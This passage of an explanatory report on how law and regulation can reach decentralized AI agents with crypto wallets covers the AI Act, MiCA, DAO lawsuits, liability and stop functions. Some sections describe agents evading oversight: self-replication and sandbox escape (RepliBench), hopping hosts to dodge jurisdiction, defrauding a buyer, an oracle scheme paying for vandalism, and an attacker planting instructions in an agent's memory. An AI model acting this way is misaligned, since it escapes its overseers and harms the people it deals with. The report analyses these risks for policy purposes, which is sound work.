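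The problem is more basic when the provider is unknown. Non-EU providers of high-risk systems must appoint an authorised representative. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes the representative as someone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. The Act also places duties on importers, who bring a foreign company's system to the EU market. An anonymous developer would not appoint a representative, and an agent that sells directly over the internet needs no importer. Hu and Rong note that even the Act's open-source exemptions are written for identifiable providers and do not cover pseudonymous developers.

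EU product-safety rules, which also apply to AI systems, would still let national authorities order internet companies to restrict access to a website if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. French authorities could use this power to cut most customers off from the agent's website, though not from its address on Ethereum. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act also divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. For an agent built on another company's model, several offices may first have to agree on which of them should act.

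### MiCA and "fully decentralised" services

The agent in the example also runs a financial business. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), the EU's main law on cryptocurrency, has applied to exchanges and similar services since 30 December 2024, whether or not they use AI. A business that exchanges one crypto-asset for another for clients in the EU normally needs authorisation. To get it, the business must have its registered office and effective management in the EU, and at least one director who lives there.

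There are two possible exemptions from MiCA. A firm outside the EU may serve a European client who approached it entirely on their own initiative, but the developer can't use this exemption after advertising in French. One of MiCA's recitals also excludes services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary".

MiCA does not define full decentralization, but under the same recital it covers services that people or companies provide or control, directly or indirectly, even if part of the service is decentralized. Running the exchange through a smart contract therefore does not exclude it from MiCA if a company operates the website, sets the fees or can change the contract. The developer in Singapore would probably remain in scope if they kept an administrator key or collected the profits, even though the trades settle on Ethereum.

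It is sensible for MiCA to cover partly decentralized services, because few services are decentralized at every stage. If decentralizing one part were enough, any exchange could escape regulation by moving its final step to a blockchain. But this also gives builders who want to avoid MiCA a reason to give up all control, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk agents to keep some. A developer whose lending agent also exchanges tokens cannot easily avoid MiCA and comply with Article 14 at the same time.

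An agent that no person controls would be a harder case. An exchange made only of smart contracts can swap two tokens in one transaction, so the customer never has to trust anyone with the money. The agent in the example, however, took the buyer's USDC first and promised to send ether later. That made it an intermediary in the everyday sense, so the exclusion may not fit it. But MiCA imposes duties on persons and undertakings, and an ownerless agent is neither a person nor clearly an undertaking. It could not obtain authorisation, and a regulator that considered it illegal would have nobody to fine.

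### What regulators said in 2026

Regulators have mostly treated agents as a new use of systems they already regulate. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act, which Gardhouse and colleagues quote, takes the view that an agent will contain at least a general-purpose model and will count as an AI system. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary framework for agents, under which people remain accountable for what their agents do.

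American financial regulators focused on the assets. Wu reports that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued joint guidance in March 2026 that sorts tokens into five categories. The categories help determine which rules apply to a token an agent sells, but not who is responsible for the sale.

Wu concludes that existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but that responsibility is unresolved when an anonymous developer deploys one on decentralized infrastructure. The official statements fit that assessment, since they address companies and other organisations that can respond to them.

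### Moving to a permissive state

The best argument for territorial invalidity is that an agent able to rent its own machines may leave a country before the courts there have finished dealing with it. If a request for legal help takes six months and the agent changes host every week, it will have used 26 hosts by the time the answer arrives. An investigator may also need help from every country on the route, so one country's refusal to cooperate could be enough to block the investigation. Qu and colleagues similarly warn that moving between hosts and countries could weaken regulation based on location.

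Bitcoin mining gives this argument some historical support. When China banned mining in 2021, miners moved their machines abroad. Hu and Rong cite this as evidence that activity migrates to more permissive places. An agent could move more easily than the miners did, because it would only have to copy some files and its keys, while they had to ship heavy equipment and find cheap electricity.

But the miners moved to other legal systems. Many went to the United States, where they now lease buildings, sign contracts and, if they are public companies, report their power capacity to the SEC. China failed to end mining worldwide but drove much of it out of the country. A regulator that wants only to protect people in its own country may be satisfied with a similar result.

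An agent's choice of host is also limited. Wu notes that most machines on decentralized computing networks are in OECD countries, a group of mostly wealthy democracies with working courts. An agent could rent elsewhere, but it would have fewer machines to choose from, and fewer still if it needed a TEE or a powerful graphics processor.

When an agent moves to a server in another country, its developer and victims stay where they are. Circle has issued USDC in the EU through a French company since 2024, so French authorities can approach a domestic company about the stolen money, wherever the agent's server is. Even the physical network the agent runs on is subject to national jurisdiction, as Hu and Rong acknowledge in *Sovereign Agents*.

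A more careful fraudster would avoid most of these points of contact. Suppose the developer was anonymous, the agent accepted only ether, and its hosts were in countries that ignored foreign requests. French law would still forbid the fraud, and a French court could still hear the case. But if the agent took small amounts from many people, few victims would find it worth suing, and the police would have to connect hundreds of minor complaints before they saw a reason to pursue an expensive investigation abroad.

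## Who answers for the harm an agent does?

The buyer in Lyon who lost 5,000 USDC cannot sue the agent that took the money, because an AI system is not a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed a law to do so. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Courts treat an agent as something people made and used, and they look for the person or company responsible.

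Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but few judges are likely to disagree.

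### The people behind an agent

The table lists the people whom a victim or regulator could pursue. Details vary from country to country.

| Candidate | Legal theory | What the claimant has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Contract, agency or negligence | The agent was acting for the deployer and broke a promise, or the deployer instructed or supervised it carelessly |
| Developer | Negligence or product liability | Careless design, or a defect, caused the harm |
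| Model provider | Negligence or product liability for a component | The model was at fault, rather than the harness or an attacker |
| Host | Negligence or assisting a wrong | The host knew what the agent was doing and kept serving it |
| Token-holders | Partnership or unincorporated association | They ran the business together, and the defendant was one of them |
| Beneficiary | Unjust enrichment | The defendant received the victim's money and has no right to keep it |
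| Whoever runs a financial service | Financial regulation | The service needed a licence and had none |

The buyer's simplest claim is against the deployer, for breach of contract. Under ordinary agency law, an employer answers for what an employee does on the job. A program cannot be an agent in this legal sense, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The deployer can still be bound by a program's contracts, because in most American states two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The buyer would have to show that the agent promised to send ether and did not, but not that the developer meant to cheat anyone.

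Fraud is harder to prove because it depends on what somebody knew. In April 2017, a fault on the Singapore exchange Quoine led a trading firm's program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against it in 2020. To decide whether the trading firm knew of the mistake, the judges looked at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote the software. This worked because the program followed fixed rules. A language-model agent may make a false promise that its developer never thought of, and a court would then learn little about the trade from the developer's state of mind.

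Negligence does not require intent. The buyer would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, broke it and so caused the loss. But American and English courts often reject negligence claims from people who lost only money.

Product liability has a similar limit. A new EU directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a purely financial loss like the buyer's. It also excludes free open-source software that developers supply outside any business.

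A model provider can face product liability claims as the maker of a component. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google, which had allegedly supplied part of the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the product was defective.

Before any of these theories can work, somebody has to find out which program did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an imaginary example in which a man asks an AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents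 no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the program that approved the connection. The program's name includes "Claude", but that is poor evidence against Anthropic, Claude's maker, because a customer is more likely to be at fault.

Each payment a DeAgent makes can be traced to a known address because it carries that address's signature. But the signature does not identify who launched the agent or which of several copies made the decision.

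A host or a beneficiary may be easier to find. EU law generally protects hosting companies from liability for customers' illegal content until they know about it, so a victim's complaint can remove the protection. A beneficiary may have to return money even if they did nothing wrong. If the agent sent the buyer's 5,000 USDC to its developer's wallet, the buyer could ask for it back whether or not the developer had planned the fraud.

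### Four conditions for regulating through people

Hu and Rong argue that all these methods share a weakness. They call the usual approach "normative address", which means telling somebody what the law requires and expecting that person to respond. It includes fines and prison sentences, but also licences, safety tests before launch and orders to build privacy into a product. It depends on the four conditions of which Tornado Cash met three, and they say that a decentralized agent can defeat each of them:

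- Identifiability: there is somebody to receive the order. An anonymous person can copy an open-source harness, give it an open-weight model and launch it from a new address.
- Detectability: officials can tell whether somebody has broken a rule. A TEE hides the agent's work even from the owner of the machine.
- Jurisdictional authority: some government has power over the person. The agent can move to a country with weaker rules.
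- Responsiveness: the person can understand the order and obey it, and obeying it changes what the system does. An agent that pays its own bills may keep running even if its launcher wants to stop it.

The second condition is much easier to meet than this suggests. Most legal cases begin with a victim's complaint rather than an inspection of the wrongdoer's systems. The buyer in Lyon knows that no ether arrived, and the blockchain records the payment. A TEE is a bigger obstacle to enforcing rules about how an agent makes decisions, such as a ban on using a borrower's race to set an interest rate, because a victim might never know that anything was wrong.

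Jurisdiction is also less of a problem than Hu and Rong suggest, because the developer and the victims do not move when the agent does.

Whether the person who launched an agent can be identified depends on how careful they are. Most people who start an agent want something from it, such as profit or fame, and collecting either can expose them. An agent that funds itself makes hiding easier, because its launcher makes no further payments for investigators to trace. But the blockchain still records the launcher's first payment and any money the agent sends back.

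Only responsiveness fails because of the design itself, which is the incapacitation gap that Tornado Cash illustrated.

Hu and Rong also argue that retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation, the four classical aims of criminal justice, all fail here. Their list leaves out compensation, the main aim of a civil lawsuit. A developer with money can repay the buyer in Lyon while the agent is still running.

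### The accountability gap and the responsibility gap

The accountability gap is the failure of identifiability. Hu and Rong distinguish it from the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004, which concerns machines that learn. We normally blame people for what they could foresee and control, but the maker of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose a bank's trading program learns to manipulate a market. Everyone knows whose program it is, but perhaps nobody at the bank intended the manipulation or could have expected it.

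The accountability gap, by contrast, arises when the person to blame is unknown. A thief who launches an agent to steal deserves all the blame, since they foresaw and intended the theft, but nobody can hold them to account without knowing who they are.

The law can address Matthias's responsibility gap by making a bank pay for harm its agent causes, whether or not the bank was at fault, as product liability does with manufacturers. This rule doesn't help when whoever launched the agent is anonymous, because a court still needs to identify someone to hold liable.

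Hu and Rong also make a more radical claim. They argue that earlier writers assumed a human was present somewhere and only the conditions for blame were missing, whereas in decentralized AI "the category of responsible agent is absent". This goes too far for most agents. Somebody chose the DeAgent's instructions, put money in its wallet and started it, and that person exists even if investigators can't identify them.

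The claim is more plausible for the offspring of agents like those on Spore.fun, since no human decided to create any particular one. But people wrote the program that reproduces, and they are still responsible after the first copy, though less so as generations pass and the instructions change.

*Sovereign Agents* describes a different difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Several people contribute to the harm, but none does enough to deserve the blame alone. For example, one person writes the harness, another rents out the machine and a third launches the agent. Courts can partly address this through joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of the wrongdoers and leaves them to divide the cost among themselves. This helps if at least one of them is known and can pay. It does not cover a contributor who behaved reasonably,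 such as a programmer who published a harmless tool.

### Launching something nobody can recall

A developer who cannot stop an agent today could have decided not to launch it. On this argument, the launch itself is the wrongful act, and being unable to stop the agent later is no defence. The law in many places already treats dangerous animals this way, so a person who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes after escaping, however hard they tried to recapture it. The Dutch judges who convicted Alexey Pertsev reasoned similarly when they said he could have designed Tornado Cash to resist abuse.

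This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, because someone can be liable for a past decision even if they no longer control the agent. It also gives developers a reason to keep a stop function.

Launching an agent that no one can control would not always be wrongful. Unless a legislature imposed strict liability, like that for keeping a tiger, a victim would have to show that the launch was unreasonable given what the developer knew. An agent that posts poems and can spend $5 a day may be harmless enough to leave running. A developer could also argue that giving up control protected depositors from theft. A court could then ask whether a stop switch with no power over the money would have protected them equally well.

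The case against the developer also weakens with time. If a stranger plants a false memory in the agent four years after launch, the developer can blame the stranger. The victim would reply that such attacks are well known and the developer should have expected them. The new EU directive on product liability normally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after the product reached the market, but a self-funding agent could run for longer.

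Liability also has little effect on people who cannot pay. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of causing $5 million in losses, and a $20,000 safeguard would prevent them. The expected loss is $500,000, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But a developer who owns only $50,000 can lose no more than that. Their own expected loss is $5,000, which is less than the safeguard costs, so they save money by skipping it. If the developer is anonymous and has a one in five chance of being found, that expected loss drops to $1,000.

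When the launcher is missing or bankrupt, victims can still pursue the agent's own assets, and they can sue anyone who received the stolen money or any company that knowingly kept helping the agent. In the United States, prosecutors can also bring a forfeiture case against property itself, including cryptocurrency, without convicting its owner. Somebody must then hand the property over. The issuer of USDC, a stablecoin, can do that, but if the treasury is in ether and only the agent's program has the key, prosecutors may win the case and still be unable to collect the money.

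### How Ooki DAO lost its case

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, has already sued a defendant that had no company, directors or office. The case grew out of a trading service that a company called bZeroX ran from 2019 using smart contracts on Ethereum. Customers put up cryptocurrency as collateral, borrowed more from a common pool and bet on whether one token would rise or fall against another. Under American law, a business that offers such bets to the public generally has to register and check its customers' identities. bZeroX did neither. It collected fees and held administrator keys that let it update the code, pause trading and move customers' funds.

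In August 2021, bZeroX handed the service to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, whose token holders then voted on how to use the keys. Customers kept making the same trades and paying fees. The CFTC alleged that the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, expected the change to protect the service from regulators, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023).

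The plan failed first for the two founders. In September 2022, they and bZeroX settled with the CFTC for $250,000, according to Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules*. The agency sued the DAO at the same time.

When the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, it called the DAO an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the agency's test for membership, under which anyone who votes with their tokens has voluntarily joined the group. CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that this would discourage people from taking part in a DAO's decisions. Token holders could avoid membership by never voting, but would become members even if they voted to make the service obey the law.

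The CFTC also had to notify the DAO of the lawsuit. It submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Four cryptocurrency organisations, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, filed arguments about whether a DAO could be a defendant. In December 2022, Judge William Orrick ruled that the CFTC had served the papers properly and that the DAO knew about the case.

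Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. Anyone who did might have looked like a member who was liable for its debts. Judge Orrick called the absence a strategic decision and entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities law, which defines the word to include associations, and imposed the maximum penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, or $643,542 in total. The order also permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration, and required web hosts and domain companies to take down its website (CFTC, 2023).

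The judgment is a weaker precedent than these penalties suggest. Because Ooki DAO defaulted, the judge accepted the regulator's factual claims as true without a trial. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reports legal experts' view that such a judgment gives later courts limited guidance.

Ooki DAO was also an easier target than a sealed agent. Its token-holders could still update the code and pause trading, and Orrick relied on this when he found that the DAO controlled the service. If the founders had destroyed the keys, the contracts would have looked more like the Tornado Cash pools. Even with the token-holders in control, Orrick could not be sure that an order to the DAO would work, and he wrote that closing the website "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect".

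### When token-holders become partners

Victims have sued token-holders under partnership law. A general partnership exists when two or more people run a business together for profit, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner can be liable for all of the business's debts.

The first important case involved the same DAO under its earlier name. In November 2021, a hacker tricked one of its developers into giving up a key and stole about $55 million. Customers sued, and in March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let their main claim continue. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court's reasoning implies that anyone who held the governance token at the relevant time could be jointly and severally liable, unless the DAO had a legal structure that said otherwise. Joint and several liability means that a person with $100 of tokens could in theory owe the whole judgment.

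A later ruling on Lido DAO set a more sensible limit on who counts as a partner. Lido pools people's ether to fund the deposits that Ethereum's validators must lock up. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money when their price fell and sued in California, claiming that the DAO had illegally sold unregistered securities. In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Lido DAO could be a general partnership. He found that three investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could be partners because Samuels had described them as helping to run it. He dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not show that it had done more than invest.

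The Lido decision is only preliminary. Chhabria assumed the complaint was accurate and let the case go ahead. He did not find that any firm owed Samuels money, and other courts are free to disagree with him.

His approach ties liability to power, whereas the San Diego ruling could ruin someone who bought a few tokens and never used them. It would also work for AI agents. If a DAO votes on an agent's software updates, the large holders who decide those votes could be liable for what the agent does. People who buy an agent's memecoin usually have no vote and no share in a business, so a court would have little reason to call them partners. If nobody can vote, there may be no partnership to sue.

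### Companies and trusts for agents

Some lawmakers have tried to give DAOs a legal form. In 2021, Wyoming began letting a DAO register as a limited liability company. The company can own property and make contracts, and it must have a representative in the state who accepts court papers. Its members can normally lose only what they put in, so registration protects them from the kind of claim that the bZx and Lido token-holders faced. Since 2024, a DAO with at least 100 members has been able to become a special kind of non-profit association instead.

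As passed in 2021, Wyoming's law required a DAO run by an algorithm to use smart contracts that somebody could update, which excluded fully immutable systems. A state can therefore require some ability to change the code in exchange for limited liability, although a builder who dislikes the condition can leave the DAO unregistered.

Under Andy Ayrey's idea of a charitable trust for Truth Terminal, trustees would have owned the assets and had to use them for a stated purpose. An AI system cannot legally own them, but a charitable trust does not need an owner who benefits from it, only a purpose that the law accepts as charitable. Victims could sue the trustees, and a court could replace trustees who misused the money.

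The trustees would need real control of the assets. If they signed the documents while the agent kept the only private key, they would be legally responsible for money they could not move. If they held the key, they could obey a court order, but the agent would no longer be sovereign. Having trustees hold the key suits Truth Terminal, which had a known creator and depended on ordinary companies anyway.

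### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for AI agents, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners' names would be public, and a sale of the company would take effect only once recorded.

The A-corp would act through digital signatures:

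1. The owner gives a master key to an AI manager.
2. The manager issues more limited credentials to other agents. One might be able to read the accounts, while another could spend up to $100.
3. Each agent attaches its credential whenever it acts for the company.
4. The bank or other business on the receiving end checks that the credential is genuine and covers the action.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the credential back through the manager to the company and its owners.

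An action that carried a valid credential would count as the A-corp's own, so the company could not escape liability by saying that a junior agent had exceeded its instructions. In the home internet example, investigators could find the company behind the connection without deciding whether 17 copies of one assistant are one agent or 17.

Arbel and colleagues say this solves two problems. The simpler one, "thin identity", is connecting an action to a human. The other, "thick identity", is picking out a group of AI systems that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the systems that caused the harm. They argue that human liability alone will never be enough, because people use agents to avoid supervising every decision. They compare relying on it to having a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for a murder by an employee but could not punish the murderer.

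The A-corp proposal relies on money, which agents need to buy computing power for almost any goal. If a court takes an A-corp's money after it causes harm, its managers have less to spend on their goals. This should lead them to avoid causing harm and to be careful about which agents they trust with credentials. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and disappear.

This may be too optimistic about how agents behave. A model that follows an instruction planted by an attacker does not weigh the risk of a fine. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, so its manager might take bigger risks as the balance falls. A fine also works only if a court can take the money, which may be impossible if the manager keeps it in ether under a key that no human holds.

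Limited liability creates another weakness. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to what they had invested, partly to encourage people to register. An A-corp with $5,000 could then do $5 million of damage and leave its victims with almost nothing. They answer that courts could make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners would also be liable for harm they ordered or carelessly allowed. They add that the law could expand these exceptions or remove limited liability if experience showed that owners were escaping liability too easily.

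Few fraudsters would register voluntarily, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough. Legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that the law should ban companies run by algorithms because they would be most useful to criminals. A public list of owners would make an A-corp less attractive to them than an ordinary anonymous company, but criminals could still launch unregistered agents.

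The table compares what the three proposals would give a victim and a regulator.

| Legal shell | Whom a victim can sue | Whose money is available | Who could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO company | The company | The company's, and rarely the members' | The members, if the contracts let them |
| Charitable trust | The trustees | The trust's, and the trustees' own if they broke their duties | The trustees, if they hold the keys or run the server |
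| A-corp | The corporation | The corporation's, and the owners' in cases such as fraud or neglect | The owners, if they kept a way to take back the master key or shut down the host |

The last column depends on the agent's technical design, not its legal form. Hu and Rong make this objection to the A-corp. They accept that it gives the law somebody to address, but point out that punishing the owners does not by itself stop an agent that runs on open-weight models and sealed hardware. They also warn that owners could take the blame for a system they cannot change.

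The second point is weaker if the owners chose that design, because nobody has to own an A-corp and an owner who gave up every control before launch took a known risk. But the first point is right. If the agent that cheated the buyer in Lyon belonged to an A-corp, the buyer could sue a named company and perhaps recover the 5,000 USDC. The court could dissolve the company the next day, and banks would then reject its credentials. But Ethereum does not check company registers, so the agent could still make the same false offer to someone else.

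## What can regulators do instead?

Closing the company behind an agent may not stop the agent, so regulators need other ways to change what it does. They could put duties on the people who launch agents, the businesses that supply them, the builders of the contracts that hold their money, or the designers of the protocols they use.

| Approach | Who must comply | What it reaches | Where it fails | What it costs lawful users |
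|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before launch | Developers and deployers | Agents from people and companies that come forward | Anonymous launches, and agents that change after testing | Fees, delay and the loss of anonymity |
| Duties on suppliers | Hosts, stablecoin issuers, exchanges | Any agent that buys from them, even if nobody knows who launched it | Suppliers in uncooperative countries, and agents on private hardware | Identity checks and mistaken freezes |
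| Required stop functions | Builders of contracts and wallets | Money inside the contract | Contracts without the function, and money held elsewhere | Slower payments, and key-holders who may misuse their power |
| Rules built into protocols | Protocol designers, chip makers, blockchain communities | Every agent that uses the protocol | Agents that use a different protocol or an altered copy | Rules that are hard to appeal or correct |

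### The harms to prevent

Marino and Juels name three dangers of giving agents cryptocurrency. The first is autonomy, meaning that nobody can block the agent's payments. The second is anonymity. Investigators may be unable to link a crime to a particular agent, or even tell whether a program or a person committed it, so nobody can measure how common crimes by agents are. The third is automaticity. A smart contract guarantees payment for finished work, so strangers will work for an agent they have no reason to trust.

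In Marino and Juels's example of an agent that launches a pyramid scheme, the first danger keeps the scheme running, the second hides which agent started it, and the third lets the agent use the proceeds to hire help. Their argument is about what could happen and is not backed by experiments. They concede that public ledgers can expose people and that fears about AI may prove overblown.

The research group IC3's survey of cryptocurrency and AI, which the University of Bern announced in June 2026, also warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", meaning agents that nobody can shut down. Someone could launch one on purpose, or an agent built to serve customers could escape its sandbox and copy itself. The survey reports no case of either. It cites RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark that tested whether models could copy themselves to outside machines. The models could rent cloud servers and write programs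 that spread, but they could not complete the whole process, though newer models may do better.

According to the same survey, "merely possessing a wallet does not make AI agents independent of human control", contrary to a popular claim. A wallet only lets an agent make payments without asking a person each time, which a program connected to a bank can also do. People often confuse this with "intelligence autonomy", which means the agent acts on its own perception and learning, and "execution autonomy", which means others cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, so a law that treated every agent with a wallet as dangerous would cover many harmless shopping assistants. An agent's hosting and its ability to copy itself are better warning signs.

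### Duties before launch

A legislature could require anyone who launches an agent to name a responsible person, set money aside for victims and test the agent first.

Requiring a named person gives victims somebody to sue, and requiring a bond gives developers a stronger reason to prevent harm. In the earlier example, a developer who owned only $50,000 saved money by skipping a $20,000 safeguard against a 10% chance of $5 million in losses. If the law required a $200,000 bond, which a backer would put up and lose if the agent caused harm, the developer and the backer would together have $250,000 at stake. Their expected loss without the safeguard would be $25,000, so the safeguard would be worth buying. The bond would still cover only 4% of the victims' losses.

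Insurance could cover all of the damage. Without the safeguard, an insurer would have to charge at least $500,000 to break even, so it would probably insist on the safeguard. But insurers set prices from past claims, and these agents have almost none. The same requirement would also shut out harmless projects. Nobody should need a $200,000 bond to launch an agent that posts poems and spends $5 a day, so the amount would have to depend on how much damage the agent could do.

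Marino and Juels recommend that developers test whether an agent tends to do harm with cryptocurrency before they give it any. They also recommend testing whether agents without a wallet can get one unaided, because language models can learn to use tools without being taught. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already included setting up a Bitcoin wallet in its tests for self-replication.

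A test result applies only to the version tested. Hu and Rong point out that a person can reconfigure an open-source harness in hours, and that new variants appear faster than a licensing office could track them. Remote attestation would help, because a regulator could publish the measurements of approved programs and customers could compare them with an agent's quote. The comparison would reveal a changed program, but not a planted memory or a different model outside the enclave.

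Some developers will not want to show their code to a regulator or a customer. The IC3 survey describes a way around this:

1. A language model inside a TEE reads the agent's private code and looks for backdoors, known flaws and unsafe components.
2. It gives the code a score, and the hardware signs the score together with a hash of the code.
3. A customer checks that the agent's own quote contains the same hash.

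The customer learns the score and can confirm, without seeing the code, that it belongs to the program now running. But a developer could write code that fools the auditing model. The survey lists this as an open research problem.

None of these duties stops someone from launching an agent anonymously and ignoring them. But the duties can still affect that person if hosts and exchanges refuse to serve agents without a registered owner.

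### Duties on suppliers

A host can shut down a machine, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze an address, without knowing who launched the agent. The law could require these companies to check their customers' identities, keep records and act quickly on official orders.

RepliBench offers some evidence that identity checks work, because the models it tested had particular trouble passing them. A person who wanted the agent to succeed could pass the check for it, but the supplier would then have that person's name.

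Financial regulation already relies on this approach. In 2013, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network decided that companies exchanging cryptocurrency on behalf of customers counted as money transmitters, but people who only used it did not. Most checks therefore take place when people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The IC3 survey notes that an agent paying other agents from its own wallet never goes through these checks. Marino and Juels add that agents will need exchanges less as more suppliers accept stablecoins directly, although this strengthens the stablecoin issuer's position.

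One proposal is for issuers to ask for proof of human approval before allowing an unusual payment, for instance through a fingerprint or face scan in a phone app. But an agent might trick its owner into approving a bad payment. A sealed agent with no owner could not get approval, so the rule would amount to a partial ban on such agents. The rule would also inconvenience people who make large but legitimate payments.

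Marino and Juels also want researchers to develop software that recognises agents by their transaction patterns. Even an accurate system would make many mistakes, because most users are innocent. Suppose 1,000 of a million wallets belong to harmful agents. A system that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 990 harmful wallets and 9,990 innocent ones. Only about one flagged wallet in 11 would be harmful, so an issuer that froze them all would mostly freeze innocent people's money. Issuers should therefore investigate flagged wallets before freezing them.

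Regulators could also look at oracles, services that bring outside information onto a blockchain. The IC3 survey explains how a criminal could use one to pay for a crime without trusting the person who commits it. In its example, a contract offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument:

1. A vandal chooses a distinctive detail, "red balloon", and sends the contract a sealed version of it that nobody can read or change.
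2. The vandal flies a giant red balloon from the monument, and newspapers report it.
3. The vandal reveals the detail to the contract.
4. Through an oracle, the contract asks a language model whether news reports of the vandalism mention a red balloon.
5. The model says yes, and the contract pays.

The question about the balloon sounds innocent on its own, so the survey proposes that oracles also show the model the contract's code. The model could then refuse to help when the purpose looks criminal. However, it would sometimes refuse honest customers, and somebody could set up a rival oracle without the check.

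Supplier duties fail most clearly when an agent has no commercial supplier. Hu and Rong mention a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, that runs a compressed open-weight model. If it is in the launcher's home, regulators have no hosting company to send an order to. Police could still seize the computer if they traced it, and its owner would be a suspect.

### Article 36 of the Data Act

The EU already requires some smart contracts to have a stop function. Since September 2025, Article 36 of its Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), has required a mechanism for safely terminating and interrupting certain smart contracts (reproduced in *Chapter VIII*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman). Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act* explains that such a contract needs internal functions that can reset or stop it.

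The article also requires contracts to control access and withstand manipulation. According to Taylor Wessing, contracts must archive their code and transaction data and match the agreement they carry out. The vendor assesses its own contract and signs a declaration of compliance.

These rules cover few of the contracts that agents use, because Article 36 applies only to contracts that carry out an agreement to make data available. For example, it applies to a company selling farmers a smart contract that releases weather data when they pay. A treasury contract that limits an agent's spending on computing falls outside Article 36 because it involves no data-sharing agreement.

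Article 36 also applies only to vendors and to people who deploy such contracts for others as part of their business. A recital reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX excludes contracts that a company develops purely for its own use, and adds that the power to interrupt a contract "implies mutual consent by the parties". Article 36 therefore mainly lets the farmer and the company end their deal, and doesn't give regulators their own power to interrupt the contract.

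Osborne Clarke reports that blockchain developers challenged even this limited rule, the "kill switch" requirement. An immutable contract with no administrator cannot meet it, so the builder would have to give somebody the power to stop the contract.

The rule may soon disappear. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of simplifications called the Digital Omnibus. The part that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties is now law, but the changes to the Data Act are in a separate proposal, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains. Taylor Wessing says this proposal would remove the smart-contract requirements. Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, says it would replace them with a link to technical standards, and expects the change to pass. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) supports the deletion on the grounds that Article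 36 is "impracticable".

In a June 2026 draft opinion, a European Parliament committee was still discussing the deletion of Article 36 (European Parliament, 2026). The article remains in force unless the deletion becomes law. If it does, the EU will have dropped its only general stop requirement for smart contracts before the AI Act's stop requirement for high-risk systems takes effect.

### Spending caps, delays and circuit breakers

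A stop function is useful only if somebody can use it in time. The IC3 survey makes a similar point about reputation systems, which flag an agent as dangerous only after it has hurt someone. It recommends controls that work while the agent is running. For example, spending caps limit every payment in advance, and circuit breakers suspend the agent when it behaves strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash.

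According to the University of Bern, Ari Juels, who co-edited the survey, compared carelessly combining cryptocurrency and AI to "soldering Jell-O". Cryptography follows exact rules, while nobody fully understands a language model. An exact rule is most useful where it limits the model's access to money, as a spending cap does.

Suppose an agent has $50,000 in a treasury contract and normally spends $40 a day. The contract allows at most $200 per calendar day. It also names five guardians, any three of whom can use their keys together to pause payments. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an attacker plants an instruction in the agent's memory to send everything to a new address.

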